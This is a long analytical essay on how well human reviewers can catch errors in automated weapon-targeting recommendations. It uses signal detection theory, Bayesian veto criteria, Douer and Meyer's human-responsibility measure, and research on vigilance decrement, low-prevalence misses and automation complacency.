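A reviewer could catch every error by vetoing every recommendation. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) makes the general point that rejecting everything detects every error, if false alarms carry no penalty. But the weapon would then never fire, so the reviewer has to weigh the harm of striking the wrong person or object after a missed error against the loss of a valid target after a false veto.

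Suppose the reviewer has looked at a recommendation and thinks it has probability q of being wrong. Approving it has an expected loss of q × (loss from a missed error), and vetoing it has an expected loss of (1 − q) × (loss from a false veto). The reviewer should veto when approving has the higher expected loss. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the reviewer should veto only recommendations that are more likely wrong than right. If a wrong strike is 50 times as bad as a forgone valid one, the reviewer should veto whenever q is above 1 in 51, or about 2%.

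Bayes' rule supplies q. The reviewer starts from p, the share of the machine's recommendations that are wrong, and multiplies the odds p/(1 − p) by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times likelier this evidence would be if the recommendation were wrong than if it were right. It follows that the reviewer should veto when the likelihood ratio exceeds

β = [(1 − p)/p] × [cost of a false veto / cost of a missed error]

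The reviewer's criterion, β, is how many times as likely the evidence must be under an error as under a valid target before the reviewer should reject a recommendation. If 1 recommendation in 100 is wrong, and rejecting a valid target is as bad as missing an error, β is 99. Douer and Meyer use the same rule in their weapon model, but their signal is a target instead of an error.

To get from β to a catch rate, picture every recommendation with a score for how wrong it looks to the reviewer. Correct recommendations form a normal curve with its average at 0, and wrong ones form a curve of the same width with its average at d′. Halfway between the averages the likelihood ratio is 1, and its natural logarithm rises by d′ for each standard deviation to the right. The best cutoff therefore lies d′/2 + ln β/d′ above the average for correct recommendations. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*,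 a technical supplement on people who work with automated aids, has the same expression measured from the midpoint. The reviewer vetoes everything above the cutoff, so

catch rate = Φ(d′/2 − ln β/d′)

false-veto rate = Φ(−d′/2 − ln β/d′)

where Φ reverses the z used earlier: it turns a point on the standard normal curve into the proportion of the curve below that point.

### The catch rates

A reviewer with d′ = 1.5 who is shown one wrong and one correct recommendation side by side would pick out the wrong one about 86% of the time, which is respectable for a judgment made from a screen.

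If 10% of recommendations are wrong, and missing an error is as bad as rejecting a correct recommendation, β is 9 and ln β is 2.20. The cutoff is 0.75 + 1.46 = 2.21 standard deviations above the average for correct recommendations. The average wrong recommendation scores 1.5, which is below the cutoff, so the reviewer catches 24% of errors. If 1% of recommendations are wrong, the cutoff rises to 3.81 and the catch rate drops to 1%.

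| Recommendations that are wrong | Cost of a wrong strike, in lost valid strikes | Reviewer's d′ | Catch rate | False vetoes, as a share of correct recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 1.5 | 24% | 1.3% |
| 1% | 1 | 1.5 | 1% | under 0.01% |
| 10% | 50 | 1.5 | 97% | 65% |
| 1% | 50 | 1.5 | 62% | 11% |
| 0.1% | 50 | 1.5 | 11% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 50 | 0.5 | 13% | 5% |
| 1% | 50 | 3 | 90% | 4% |

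Of 10,000 recommendations, 100 are wrong, and the reviewer who catches 1% of the errors stops one. This isn't careless, because with this evidence and these weights on the two kinds of error, stopping more would block more valid strikes than wrong ones.

When a wrong strike is counted as 50 times worse, the same person, with the same eyesight and the same screen, now stops 62 of the 100 errors. The reviewer also blocks about 1,130 valid strikes, or 18 for each error caught, so some 95% of the vetoes are mistaken. A commander who saw only that record might well tell the reviewer to object less often, although the reviewer is doing what that weighting requires.

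How many errors a reviewer should catch depends heavily on how the harm of a false veto compares with the harm of a missed error. No law or directive states that ratio, and it differs between weapons. A ship's crew that stops a valid shot at an incoming missile may lose the ship. If a false veto does ten times as much harm as a missed error, the reviewer with d′ = 1.5 should catch almost none of the errors when 1% of recommendations are wrong. For a strike on a parked vehicle that will still be there tomorrow, a false veto may do almost no harm, and the best reviewer would object at the slightest doubt.

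### Why a better machine leaves the veto less to do

The first factor in β, (1 − p)/p, grows as the machine improves. Someone who knows that the machine is nearly always right should need more evidence before overruling it. A rational reviewer therefore vetoes less often and catches a smaller share of the errors, even if their attention and skill haven't changed.

A more accurate machine still leads to fewer wrong strikes. If approving a wrong strike and vetoing a correct one are treated as equally bad, cutting the share of wrong recommendations from 10% to 1% reduces the wrong strikes that get past the reviewer from about 760 per 10,000 recommendations to 99. But the veto prevents about 240 wrong strikes before the improvement and only one after it, so almost all the protection then comes from the machine's accuracy.

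With the 50-to-1 cost ratio, a more accurate machine leads to more wrong strikes, because the reviewer trusts it more and approves far more of its recommendations. About 29 wrong strikes per 10,000 recommendations go ahead when 10% of recommendations are wrong, and about 38 when 1% are wrong. The number of valid strikes also rises, from about 3,100 to 8,800, so the share of strikes that hit the wrong thing falls by about half, from 0.9% to 0.4%. Whether this is progress depends on whether one cares about the proportion of bad strikes or the number of people wrongly attacked.

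These figures hold the reviewer's d′ fixed, which is probably optimistic. Engineers tend to remove the obvious errors first, so the ones that remain are likely to be harder for anyone to see.

### Correlated errors

Correlated errors lower the reviewer's d′ because the reviewer sees only cases the machine has selected. Every harmless object among them is one the machine misclassified as hostile, and it will look hostile to the reviewer too if the reviewer sees much the same evidence.

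For the air-defence classifier described earlier, with d′ = 3 and a midway criterion, a harmless track sets off an alarm only if random noise raises its score by at least 1.5 standard deviations. Among the harmless tracks that set off alarms, noise raises the score by an average of 1.94 standard deviations. Hostile tracks can set off an alarm without this help, so the average for those that do is only 0.14. If the reviewer's noise is independent of the machine's, this doesn't affect the reviewer's evidence. But if the two have a correlation of r, the reviewer's evidence shifts in the same direction by r times as much, which brings its averages for the harmless and hostile tracks that set off alarms closer together by 1.8 × r.

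A reviewer whose d′ would be 1.5 with independent evidence has a d′ of only about 0.5 when the correlation r is around 0.55. At a correlation of 0.83, the averages are equal and d′ is zero.

With d′ = 0.5, 1% of recommendations wrong and a cost ratio of 50, the best catch rate is 13%, down from 62%, and each catch means vetoing about 40 valid strikes instead of 18. Without review, the machine's errors would be equivalent to losing 5,000 valid strikes per 10,000 recommendations. Including false vetoes, a reviewer with independent evidence reduces that loss to about 3,050, while one with correlated evidence reduces it to about 4,860, a reduction of less than 3%.

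An alternative to adding a reviewer is to set a stricter criterion for the machine. A reviewer with d′ = 1.5 stops 62% of the machine's wrong recommendations but also loses 11% of its valid targets. If the same classifier gave up 11% of its valid targets under a stricter criterion, it would make about 70% fewer wrong recommendations without a reviewer. On these numbers, someone who wants fewer wrong strikes should tighten the machine's criterion first.

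That comparison assumes that the machine's scores follow the textbook curves. A classifier might give its highest score to a bus lying on its side, and then no stricter criterion would exclude the bus. A person with a second camera, or a phone line to someone who can see the road, might still catch the error. The reviewer is most useful when the machine gives a high score to something that isn't a target, provided that whatever caused the error doesn't also mislead the reviewer.

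### The contingent criterion model

Psychologists developed the theory of such human-machine pairs for factories, flight decks and power stations. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, treated an automatic alarm and its human monitor as two detectors receiving noisy, partly correlated inputs. The alarm responds first. The monitor may then look at the data, confirm or reject the alarm, and act.

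In the usual version, which Robinson and Sorkin named the *contingent criterion model* the same year, the person has two criteria and chooses between them depending on whether the machine has raised an alarm. The person needs less evidence than usual to agree that there is a signal after an alarm, and more when there is no alarm. A reviewer of targets who needs little evidence to agree with an alarm needs a lot to veto it, so the β derived above is the criterion for use after an alarm, expressed in terms of vetoing instead of agreeing.

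The performance of the pair follows from the parts:

pair's hit rate = (machine's hit rate × person's hit rate after an alarm) + (machine's miss rate × person's hit rate after silence)

The pair's false-alarm rate has the same form. A person who can only veto never acts when the machine raises no alarm, so the second term is zero and both rates are simple products. That person can reduce the machine's false alarms only by also reducing its hits.

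Sorkin and Woods found that the joint performance of a person and an alarm depended heavily on how the person's strategy interacted with the alarm's threshold. Designers usually set the threshold where the alarm would do best on its own. Sorkin and Woods showed that this setting is not the best for the pair, and that choosing the threshold with the operator's workload in mind could improve performance greatly. For weapons, this counts against the common practice of having engineers tune a classifier and someone else add a human veto afterwards.

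How good can the pair be? Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, computed the best achievable result when the machine gives only a yes or a no, the two sources of evidence are uncorrelated, and the person may overrule the machine in either direction. A simple formula fits their results closely:

best joint d′ ≈ √(d′ₕ² + d′ₘ² − 0.3 × d′ₕ × d′ₘ)

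where h stands for the human and m for the machine. Two detectors that each have a d′ of 1 reach about 1.3 together. A person with d′ = 1 and a machine with d′ = 2 reach 2.06, hardly more than the machine alone. For the classifier with d′ = 3 and the reviewer with d′ = 1.5, the formula gives about 3.15. Meyer and Kuchar consider such figures probably too high for real systems, because operators and aids often receive correlated information.

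The person and machine together can also be less accurate than the better of the two alone. This happens when the machine is much more sensitive and the person trusts it even modestly less than they should, or when the person is more sensitive and trusts the machine too much.

### How people use a good aid

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, measured how far people fall short of the ideal. In three experiments, 113 volunteers looked at squares of blue and orange dots, split about 52 to 48, and judged which colour was more common. For half of the scored trials, they had help from an automated aid with a d′ of 3, which was right 93% of the time. The experimenters told them its accuracy and said they were free to disagree with it.

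The aid raised the volunteers' d′ by an average of 0.54. But an ideal user of the contingent criterion strategy would have gained a further 0.69, and the volunteers would have done better by leaving every decision to whichever was the better judge, themselves or the aid. Having the aid also show how strong its evidence was made no credible difference, nor did awarding the volunteers points for correct answers.

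They moved their criteria in the right direction, but not far enough, so they overruled a good aid too often. After a "yes" from the aid, their average criterion was 0.54 standard deviations to the lenient side of neutral, while the ideal was 1.19.

If the aid's "yes" counts as a recommendation and the volunteer's disagreement as a veto, the value of the veto depends on how harmful it is to miss a wrong recommendation compared with blocking a correct one. Of 1,000 recommendations, about 67 would be wrong. A volunteer with an unaided d′ of 2, roughly the average here, and the average criterion would stop about 45 of those, along with about 58 correct ones. The 22 missed errors and 58 false vetoes add up to 80 mistakes, compared with 67 for the aid alone. The ideal reviewer would have stopped only about 28 of the wrong recommendations and 13 of the correct ones, for 52 mistakes.

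The volunteers did badly by that count, which gives missed errors and false vetoes equal weight. If a missed error were 50 times as bad as a false veto, their stubbornness would be an advantage, because they let 22 errors through where the "ideal" reviewer let through 39. Researchers in this field usually call such behaviour disuse of the aid, though it might be called caution in someone reviewing strikes.

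Later work has found the same pattern. *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (2020) reports that people used an aid almost ideally when it was barely better than chance, and much less efficiently as its reliability rose. The first result is less impressive than it seems because, as *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018) explains, the best way to use a nearly worthless aid is to ignore it. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* replicated the shortfall. In *Leaving money on the table* (2025), a study of 127 people, performance fell furthest below the ideal when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest.

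Meyer and Kuchar connect these results to an older finding called "sluggish beta", that people adjust their criterion too little when the frequency of signals or the consequences of mistakes change. A sluggish reviewer would veto more often than is optimal when errors are rare, and less often than is optimal when errors are terrible. When errors are both rare and terrible, these tendencies oppose each other, and we can't tell from these experiments which would be stronger. The aid in the dot experiments was wrong about once in 14 trials, the volunteers found out after each answer whether they were right, and nobody hurried them. People's behaviour changes in other ways when they keep long watches with few errors or must decide within seconds.

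### How much of the decision is the human's

Douer and Meyer study the same pair, but they measure how much of the final decision comes from the person rather than how many errors the person stops.

Their measure uses *entropy*, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. In general,

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

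where the sum runs over the possible outcomes. Let X be the person's choice to engage or abort, and Y the machine's label, "target" or "noise". H(X) is an outsider's uncertainty about what the person will do. H(X|Y) is what remains of that uncertainty once the outsider knows the machine's label. The human share of causal responsibility is

H(X|Y) / H(X)

The share is 0 if the person always follows the machine, because the label then determines the choice, and 1 if the person ignores the machine, because the label then doesn't help predict the choice.

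In the weapon example, 20% of the objects the system detects are targets. The person and the machine each observe a different property of the object, so their evidence is uncorrelated. Both assign the same values to the possible outcomes, and the person knows how good the machine is and combines all the information rationally. The person can abort an engagement the machine proposes or engage an object the machine classified as noise.

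By their equations, if the machine has a d′ of 2 and the person a d′ of 1, the machine labels 19% of objects as targets, and the person engages 92% of those and under 1% of the rest. The entropy of the person's choice is 0.69 bits, of which 0.13 bits remain once the label is known, a share of just under 20%.

The same result holds generally. When the machine's d′ is more than twice the person's, the human share is below 20%, and when it is more than three times the person's, the share is close to zero. If the two are equally sensitive, the share is 40–60% when both are good and 60–80% when both are poor, because the person has little reason to rely on a poor machine.

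The share is the same for a person in the loop and a person on the loop. Douer and Meyer conclude that the difference between the two arrangements is not always as large as people think. The equal share follows from leaving out time, because the two arrangements differ only when the person fails to decide before the deadline.

In their example, Douer and Meyer penalize a wrong engagement only two-thirds as heavily as a missed target. They report that other values do not change the conclusions as long as the person and the machine use the same ones. The conclusions do change when the two use different values. With a machine three times as sensitive as the person, the human share is under 10% if their criteria are similar, but rises to 40–50% if the criteria differ by a factor of more than ten. A reviewer who thinks wrong strikes are far worse than the designers assumed therefore has good reason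 to overrule a machine, even one that is better at telling targets from non-targets.

### Testing the model on people

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the model on students in Tel Aviv. Sixty students acted as quality inspectors who had to reject defective items, which were rectangles that tended to be longer than the intact ones. A red or green light showed how an automatic classifier had classified each item. The experimenters varied how much the two sets of lengths overlapped, so that half the students had a d′ of 1 and the other half had a d′ of 2.3. Every student worked with both a weak classifier (d′ of 1) and a strong one (d′ of 2.3).

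| Student's d′ | Classifier's d′ | Predicted human share | Measured human share | Joint d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% | 2.1 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 2.6 |

The predictions are fairly accurate in three rows but not in the second, where weak judges worked with a strong machine. A rational person would have contributed 12% of the decision, but these students contributed 46%. Their joint d′ of 2.0 was below the classifier's 2.3, so they would have done better to copy the light. Douer and Meyer think the students overestimated their own ability.

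A second experiment, with 30 students who all had a d′ of 1, repeated that condition and measured a human share of 43%. It also included a classifier with the same d′ of 2.3 that was set to flag 80% of items so that it missed almost no defects. Only about half of its red lights were correct. The model predicted that people would rely on this classifier much less, with a human share of 73%, and the measured share was 85%.

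The assumption of a rational human therefore fails most clearly when a strong machine is paired with a weaker reviewer, which is the situation that matters most for advanced weapons. The human has too much influence in this situation, at least when the reviewers are students with time to think and only points and a small prize at stake.

The assumption of uncorrelated evidence is harder to defend for weapons. Douer and Meyer suggest that it may hold when, for example, the person uses an optical image and the machine uses an electromagnetic signature, but many operators see only what the machine's own sensors send them. Douer and Meyer also assume that the reviewer knows how reliable the machine is. If 1 recommendation in 100 is wrong but a reviewer with d′ = 1.5 and a cost ratio of 50 believes that only 1 in 1,000 is, the reviewer will catch 11% of the errors instead of 62%. The true rate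 can also change suddenly, for instance when refugees start using a road that only army trucks used before. Douer and Meyer acknowledge that their model requires stable conditions and leaves out time limits.

### Does a small share mean a worthless veto?

Douer and Meyer warn that keeping people in the loop as machines improve may only satisfy regulations, without any real effect on performance. The low human shares seem to support this warning, but they measure influence, and a veto could be valuable even when the human has very little influence.

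In a hypothetical case, a machine labels half of all objects as targets, with 1 label in 100 wrong, and a perfect reviewer stops every wrong engagement and no correct one. By the entropy measure, the human share is 4%, because an outsider who knows the label can predict nearly every decision. If the reviewer instead tossed a coin over each proposed target, the human share would be 62%, but half the errors would go through and the military would lose half its valid targets.

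A perfect reviewer of a good machine should have a small share, since there is little to correct. But the students with weak eyesight and a strong classifier had a share nearly four times as large as it should have been, which made the results worse.

The measure is better suited to the question of blame. An operator whose choices were almost entirely predictable from the machine's label can fairly object if an inquiry treats the decision as theirs. Elish called this situation a moral crumple zone. But an average over all decisions can mislead even about blame, because the perfect reviewer with a 4% share had complete control over each wrong engagement and would rightly be blamed for deliberately letting one through.

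*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) calls oversight effective if it reliably reduces the risks of using the system. This definition is better suited to judging protection against misidentification. Under it, the reviewer with independent evidence, who catches 62% of errors, is effective but also rejects many valid targets. The reviewer with correlated evidence, who catches 13%, is barely effective, and the one who catches 1% is not effective, even though all three act perfectly rationally.

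### What one would have to measure

To determine how many of a particular weapon's errors reviewers can catch, testers would need to show real reviewers real recommendations, including some known to be wrong, and count both the errors and the valid engagements they stop. Counting only the errors would reward reviewers for rejecting too much. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), on tests of how well people check AI-assisted work, recommends including true but surprising statements alongside false ones, so that candidates gain nothing by doubting everything odd. A weapon test would similarly include valid targets that look unusual.

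A reviewer may also veto a wrong target for a bad reason and get credit for luck. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study in which language models rather than people did the overseeing, counts the rejection of an error as a "right-reason hit" only if the overseer also names what was actually wrong. By this standard, an operator who stops a strike on a bus should be able to say that the target is a bus.

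Testers will want plenty of machine errors, because a small sample gives an imprecise catch rate. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 errors, the true rate could plausibly be anything from 39% to 78%, and when 1% of recommendations are wrong, it takes 2,000 to produce those 20 errors. But a reviewer should use a different criterion when errors are common than when they are rare. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, a reviewer with d′ = 1.5 should catch 77% of errors when half the recommendations are wrong and 1% when one in a hundred is. A catch rate measured with common errors is therefore almost no help in predicting the catch rate in service, where errors are rare. The reviewer's d′ is a better guide, though a less reliable one if the reviewer pays less attention when errors are rare.

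Two further measurements would show whether the reviewer adds anything. In the first, reviewers judge the same objects without seeing the machine's labels. If they do much worse on the objects the machine got wrong, the errors are correlated, and a better sensor or a second source of intelligence would help more than a better-trained reviewer. In the second, the machine runs alone with a stricter criterion, chosen so that it gives up as many valid targets as the reviewer does. If it then makes as few wrong strikes as the machine and reviewer together, the reviewer does not improve accuracy.

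Such trials are expensive, and regulators in other fields are already tempted to skip them. Langer, Lazar and Baum's *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes the choice under the European Union's AI Act as one between simple checklists that may not work and empirical tests that take a lot of resources. A checklist can confirm that an operator has a stop button, the authority to use it and a training certificate, but it can't measure the operator's d′.

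## Why people miss rare errors during long watches

The catch rates calculated so far apply to a reviewer who stays equally alert throughout a shift. Real reviewers get tired and bored, and a good machine may run for hours or weeks between mistakes. Psychologists have studied people in similar jobs since the Second World War, when radar operators kept missing submarines.

### Mackworth's clock

British aircrews used airborne radar to hunt German submarines in the Bay of Biscay. The radar observers were well trained and had every reason to concentrate. But they missed more blips the longer they watched, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies review of research relevant to tank crews. The psychologist Norman Mackworth began investigating the problem in 1943, as *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025) recounts.

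In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes the test Mackworth built. A six-inch pointer moved around a blank white face, one step per second. Occasionally it skipped a step, and the volunteer had to report it. The pointer skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, so about 1 movement in 100 was a signal.

In Mackworth's two-hour sessions, detection fell by about 10 percent after the first half hour, then declined more slowly. Volunteers who took a half-hour break after 30 minutes recovered completely. Another group waited for a telephone call while they watched. When it came after an hour, with a message encouraging them to try harder, their detection rose sharply. Mackworth told a third group to expect more signals after an hour, when an aircraft on a second display would enter a danger zone, but this made no difference. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, attribute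 the call's effect to the interruption rather than the encouragement, though the call combined the two, so their effects can't be separated.

Psychologists call this fall in detection over time the *vigilance decrement*, and hundreds of experiments have reproduced it. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, combined 37 studies for the US Navy and found that detection had essentially stopped falling after about 35 minutes. The decline was small for signals that did not require the eyes to follow movement. However, Teichner had a low opinion of the evidence, because most experimenters had given their volunteers little practice and few had properly measured how well people detected the signal before the watch began.

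### What declines during a watch

The earlier reviewer, with a d′ of 1.5 and a cost ratio of 50, catches 62% of errors when 1 recommendation in 100 is wrong. If this reviewer is catching only 50% half an hour into a watch, they may have become worse at telling wrong recommendations from right ones, or they may want more evidence before objecting. They may also now be approving about one recommendation in five without looking at it.

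| State of the reviewer | Catch rate | False vetoes, as a share of correct recommendations | d′ calculated from those two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 62% | 11% | 1.5 |
| Sensitivity has fallen by a fifth | 50% | 11% | 1.2 |
| Criterion has risen by 0.3 standard deviations | 50% | 7% | 1.5 |
| Reviewer approves 19% of cases without looking | 50% | 9% | 1.3 |

The catch rate is the same in all three cases of decline, so an experimenter who counts only detections cannot tell them apart. Counting false vetoes helps, but lapses of attention can still be mistaken for lower sensitivity and a stricter criterion. The standard formula gives that result in the last row, even though the reviewer sees as well as ever when looking.

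Researchers have disagreed about why people miss rare signals during long watches ever since they first applied signal detection theory to the problem. Klein and Feltmate trace the dispute to two papers from 1963. Broadbent and Gregory found that people became more reluctant to report signals as the watch went on, with no loss of sensitivity. Jane Mackworth and Taylor, who used a clock hand that occasionally paused, found that sensitivity declined.

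In 1979 Parasuraman offered a way to reconcile them. Volunteers listened either for a tone hidden in a burst of noise or for a tone slightly louder than usual, which required them to remember the usual loudness. Sounds came either 15 or 30 times a minute. Detections fell in every condition, but sensitivity (d′) fell only when the sounds came fast and listeners had to compare each one with the loudness they remembered.

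See and colleagues (1995) then pooled 42 studies with 138 experimental conditions and found a loss of sensitivity in the great majority of them. The average effect was 0.71, measured against the statistical noise in each study, so it does not mean that d′ itself dropped by 0.71. The loss extended beyond fast tasks that relied on memory, averaging 0.91 in the seven conditions with slow, simple sensory signals and no memory demand. See and colleagues concluded that people's ability to discriminate declines in many kinds of watch. Swets had estimated in an earlier review that significant losses were typically about 20%, and the table uses that figure.

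Some of that apparent loss may come from the way researchers calculate d′. Observers in these experiments make very few false alarms, and a measured rate of zero cannot fall further. Suppose an observer with a true d′ of 4 raises no false alarms in 100 harmless events. The formula cannot use zero, so the experimenter substitutes a small figure such as 0.5%. If the observer's criterion then becomes stricter, hits might fall from 90% to 79% while false alarms stay at zero. The calculated d′ would fall from 3.9 to 3.4, even though the true d′ is still 4.

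Thomson and colleagues tested this explanation by asking people to respond to the names of four-legged animals. For one group, they mixed in the names of other creatures, which were easier to mistake for targets and so produced more false alarms. When they compared responses to the targets and these lures, the criterion still became stricter over time, but sensitivity no longer declined. Klein and Feltmate accept that many reported losses of sensitivity could be artefacts of this kind, but think it would be wrong to conclude that sensitivity never declines.

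McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, found a better way to separate the causes of missed signals. They varied the signal's strength and plotted how often people reported a signal at each strength, which gives an S-shaped curve. A loss of sensitivity makes the curve less steep, and a stricter criterion shifts it sideways. Lapses of attention lower its ceiling, because someone who isn't looking will miss even an obvious signal. In 99 young adults, they found all three changes between the first and last blocks of the task.

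Román-Caballero and colleagues applied the same method to data from 553 people in *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms*. They found stricter criteria and more lapses, but no loss of sensitivity. They suggest that people in McCarley and Yamani's task had to remember a standard, and that this memory faded. Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026) also favour a criterion shift as the explanation in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*. The evidence is now strong for a stricter criterion and good for lapses, while a real loss of sensitivity seems to depend more on the task. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) write in *Advances in vigilance research* that the causes of these changes are still unresolved after 75 years.

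The right remedy depends on the cause. A reviewer whose criterion has become too strict needs accurate information about how often the machine is wrong and how bad a wrong strike would be. A reviewer whose attention lapses needs shorter watches or interruptions, and telling them to be more suspicious will not help with the cases they never look at. If sensitivity has fallen, a slower pace or a clearer picture might restore it. A reference image beside each target would also let reviewers compare the two directly instead of relying on memory.

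Researchers also disagree about whether a quiet watch is too easy or too hard. The traditional view was that people lose focus because they have too little to do, which suggests giving them more. But Grier et al. (2003) point out that people rate these tedious tasks as mentally demanding. If watching is exhausting, extra duties could make them miss more.

### Rare targets

People also miss rare things when they have not been watching for long and can look for as long as they like. The signal in Mackworth's test lasted only a moment, but *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that an airport screener or a radiologist has an image that stays on the screen until they move on. Someone reviewing a proposed strike on a building is in much the same position.

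Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) gave volunteers an artificial baggage-screening task and varied how often a target was present. When half the images contained a target, people missed 7% of the targets. When 1 image in 100 did, they missed 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). Psychologists call this the *prevalence effect*.

Missing a larger share of targets when they are rare is not necessarily irrational. If misses and false alarms were equally bad, the best criterion for an observer with a d′ of 3 would raise misses from 7% to 51% as targets became rare, so a miss rate of 30% is low by that standard. But a missed bomb is far worse than a needless bag search, and the screener's habits may not reflect that.

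Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) explained the effect with two thresholds, one for how much evidence a person needs before calling something a target and one for how long they look before giving up. When targets are rare, people demand more evidence and may stop sooner. Stopping early may matter less when the display is moving. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (2024) attributes misses in moving displays to how strongly an item must stand out before people respond to it.

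The best summary of the evidence is *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis by Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026). It combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each comparing a condition where targets were rare with one where about half the cases contained a target. Rarity made people's criteria much stricter, by 1.80 standard deviations of the differences between people, but had no reliable effect on sensitivity. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, possibly because journals favoured striking results, so the true average could be lower.

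Professionals showed much the same shift as novices. Radiologists miss up to 30% of cancers and baggage screeners up to 95% of targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. These figures don't show that rarity causes the misses, since a well-hidden weapon would be hard to find at any frequency. Caruso and colleagues provide better evidence because they compared performance on rare and common targets.

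Fleck and Mitroff (2007) had a less worrying explanation. After hundreds of empty images, people get into the habit of pressing the "no target" key and may press it before they have finished looking. In their experiment, volunteers who could correct their last answer recovered many of the targets they had missed. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) also attributes some misses to hasty key presses.

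An operator may press "approve" out of habit and realise the mistake a second later, after the missile has launched. A short delay between approval and launch, with a way to cancel, could catch such slips. But it would not help if the operator had looked properly and judged the evidence too weak to justify an objection.

In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of images, and they attribute most misses of rare targets to inattention. This is more compatible with Caruso and colleagues' result than it appears, because if people answer "no target" whenever their minds wander, both hits and false alarms go down, and some of the change will look like a stricter criterion.

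Feedback makes the prevalence effect worse. In Caruso and colleagues' analysis, the shift in criterion was about 0.97 standard deviations larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. They nearly always learned that there had been nothing to find. In some classification tasks without feedback, people do the opposite and count more doubtful cases as targets when real ones become rare. In search tasks, withholding feedback more often only weakens the usual effect.

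It is hard to say which of these a targeting reviewer resembles. Many reviewers will never learn whether a particular strike hit the right target, which should weaken the effect. But the feedback they do get may be lopsided. A commander who loses a valid target will probably complain about the veto, while a mistaken strike may go unreported for months or be recorded as a success. The reviewer could then come to think the machine is even more reliable than it is.

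### Watching a machine that is usually right

People who supervise automation usually have other work to do. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied this with a simplified flight simulator. Volunteers steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. Sometimes the system failed to respond to a fault, and the volunteer was supposed to notice and step in.

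The automation's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and alternated between high and low for others. Those whose automation had constant reliability missed far more of its failures. The failures were easy enough to see, because people who had only the gauges to watch caught nearly all of them. When other tasks compete for their attention, people stop checking a system that has been behaving predictably, which researchers call *complacency*.

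Those volunteers saw the automation fail repeatedly. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) studied a system that failed only once in a half-hour session, which is closer to the case of a highly reliable weapon. People doing several tasks were less likely to notice the failure if it came in the last ten minutes than in the first ten. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, cite that experiment as evidence that the vigilance decrement also occurs in more natural tasks than watching a clock.

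Checking less often can be a sensible use of time, even though the word "complacency" makes it sound like a character flaw. If it takes 30 seconds to check a recommendation properly and 1 in 1,000 is wrong, an operator who checks them all will spend, on average, more than eight hours per error. Anyone who also has a radio to answer and other screens to watch will be tempted to use that time differently. An organisation that wants every recommendation checked has to provide the time and accept that almost all of the checks will find no errors.

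In one respect the flight simulator task was harder than reviewing targets, because the volunteers had to notice when the automation failed to act, and nothing on the screen drew attention to the failure. A targeting system displays each of its mistakes with a box around it, so the reviewer is likely to look at it. Complacency would show up in what the reviewer does next, such as whether they open a second camera feed or check when the intelligence was last updated.

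Research on rare targets now includes AI aids. Caruso and colleagues list AI cues among the influences on the prevalence effect, but they did not test how much the cues change it. In studies of medical screening, the AI helps people find a rare cancer. A targeting reviewer has a slightly different problem, which is to find the AI's own rare mistakes.

### What reduces the misses

A well-run crew can partly solve the problems of tired or wandering attention. Mackworth's volunteers recovered fully after a half-hour break, and even very short breaks can help. In an early experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, a 30-second pause every five minutes greatly reduced both the fall in detections and the slowing of responses. A crew with enough people could adopt either schedule.

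Periodic feedback also helps. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (2026) reports that, in an 18-minute task, people who received regular feedback on their performance lost much less sensitivity than people who did not (a standardised loss of 0.40 versus 1.09). The feedback group's criteria also became less strict over time than the other group's. Feedback after every image worsens the prevalence effect, but a periodic summary can show people how they are doing without telling them hundreds of times in a row that nothing was there. However, somebody has to know the right answers to give this feedback, and on a real watch nobody may know them until long afterwards.

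Rarity itself is harder to deal with. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) tried seven ways to reduce the prevalence effect, including making people respond more slowly, having two people search together, and mixing common targets in with the rare ones. Only one method increased the detection of rare targets. It alternated long periods with few targets and no feedback with short bursts of frequent targets and feedback. The bursts also increased false alarms, as one would expect if they made people more willing to report a target but no better at distinguishing targets from other objects. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) calls the effect particularly stubborn.

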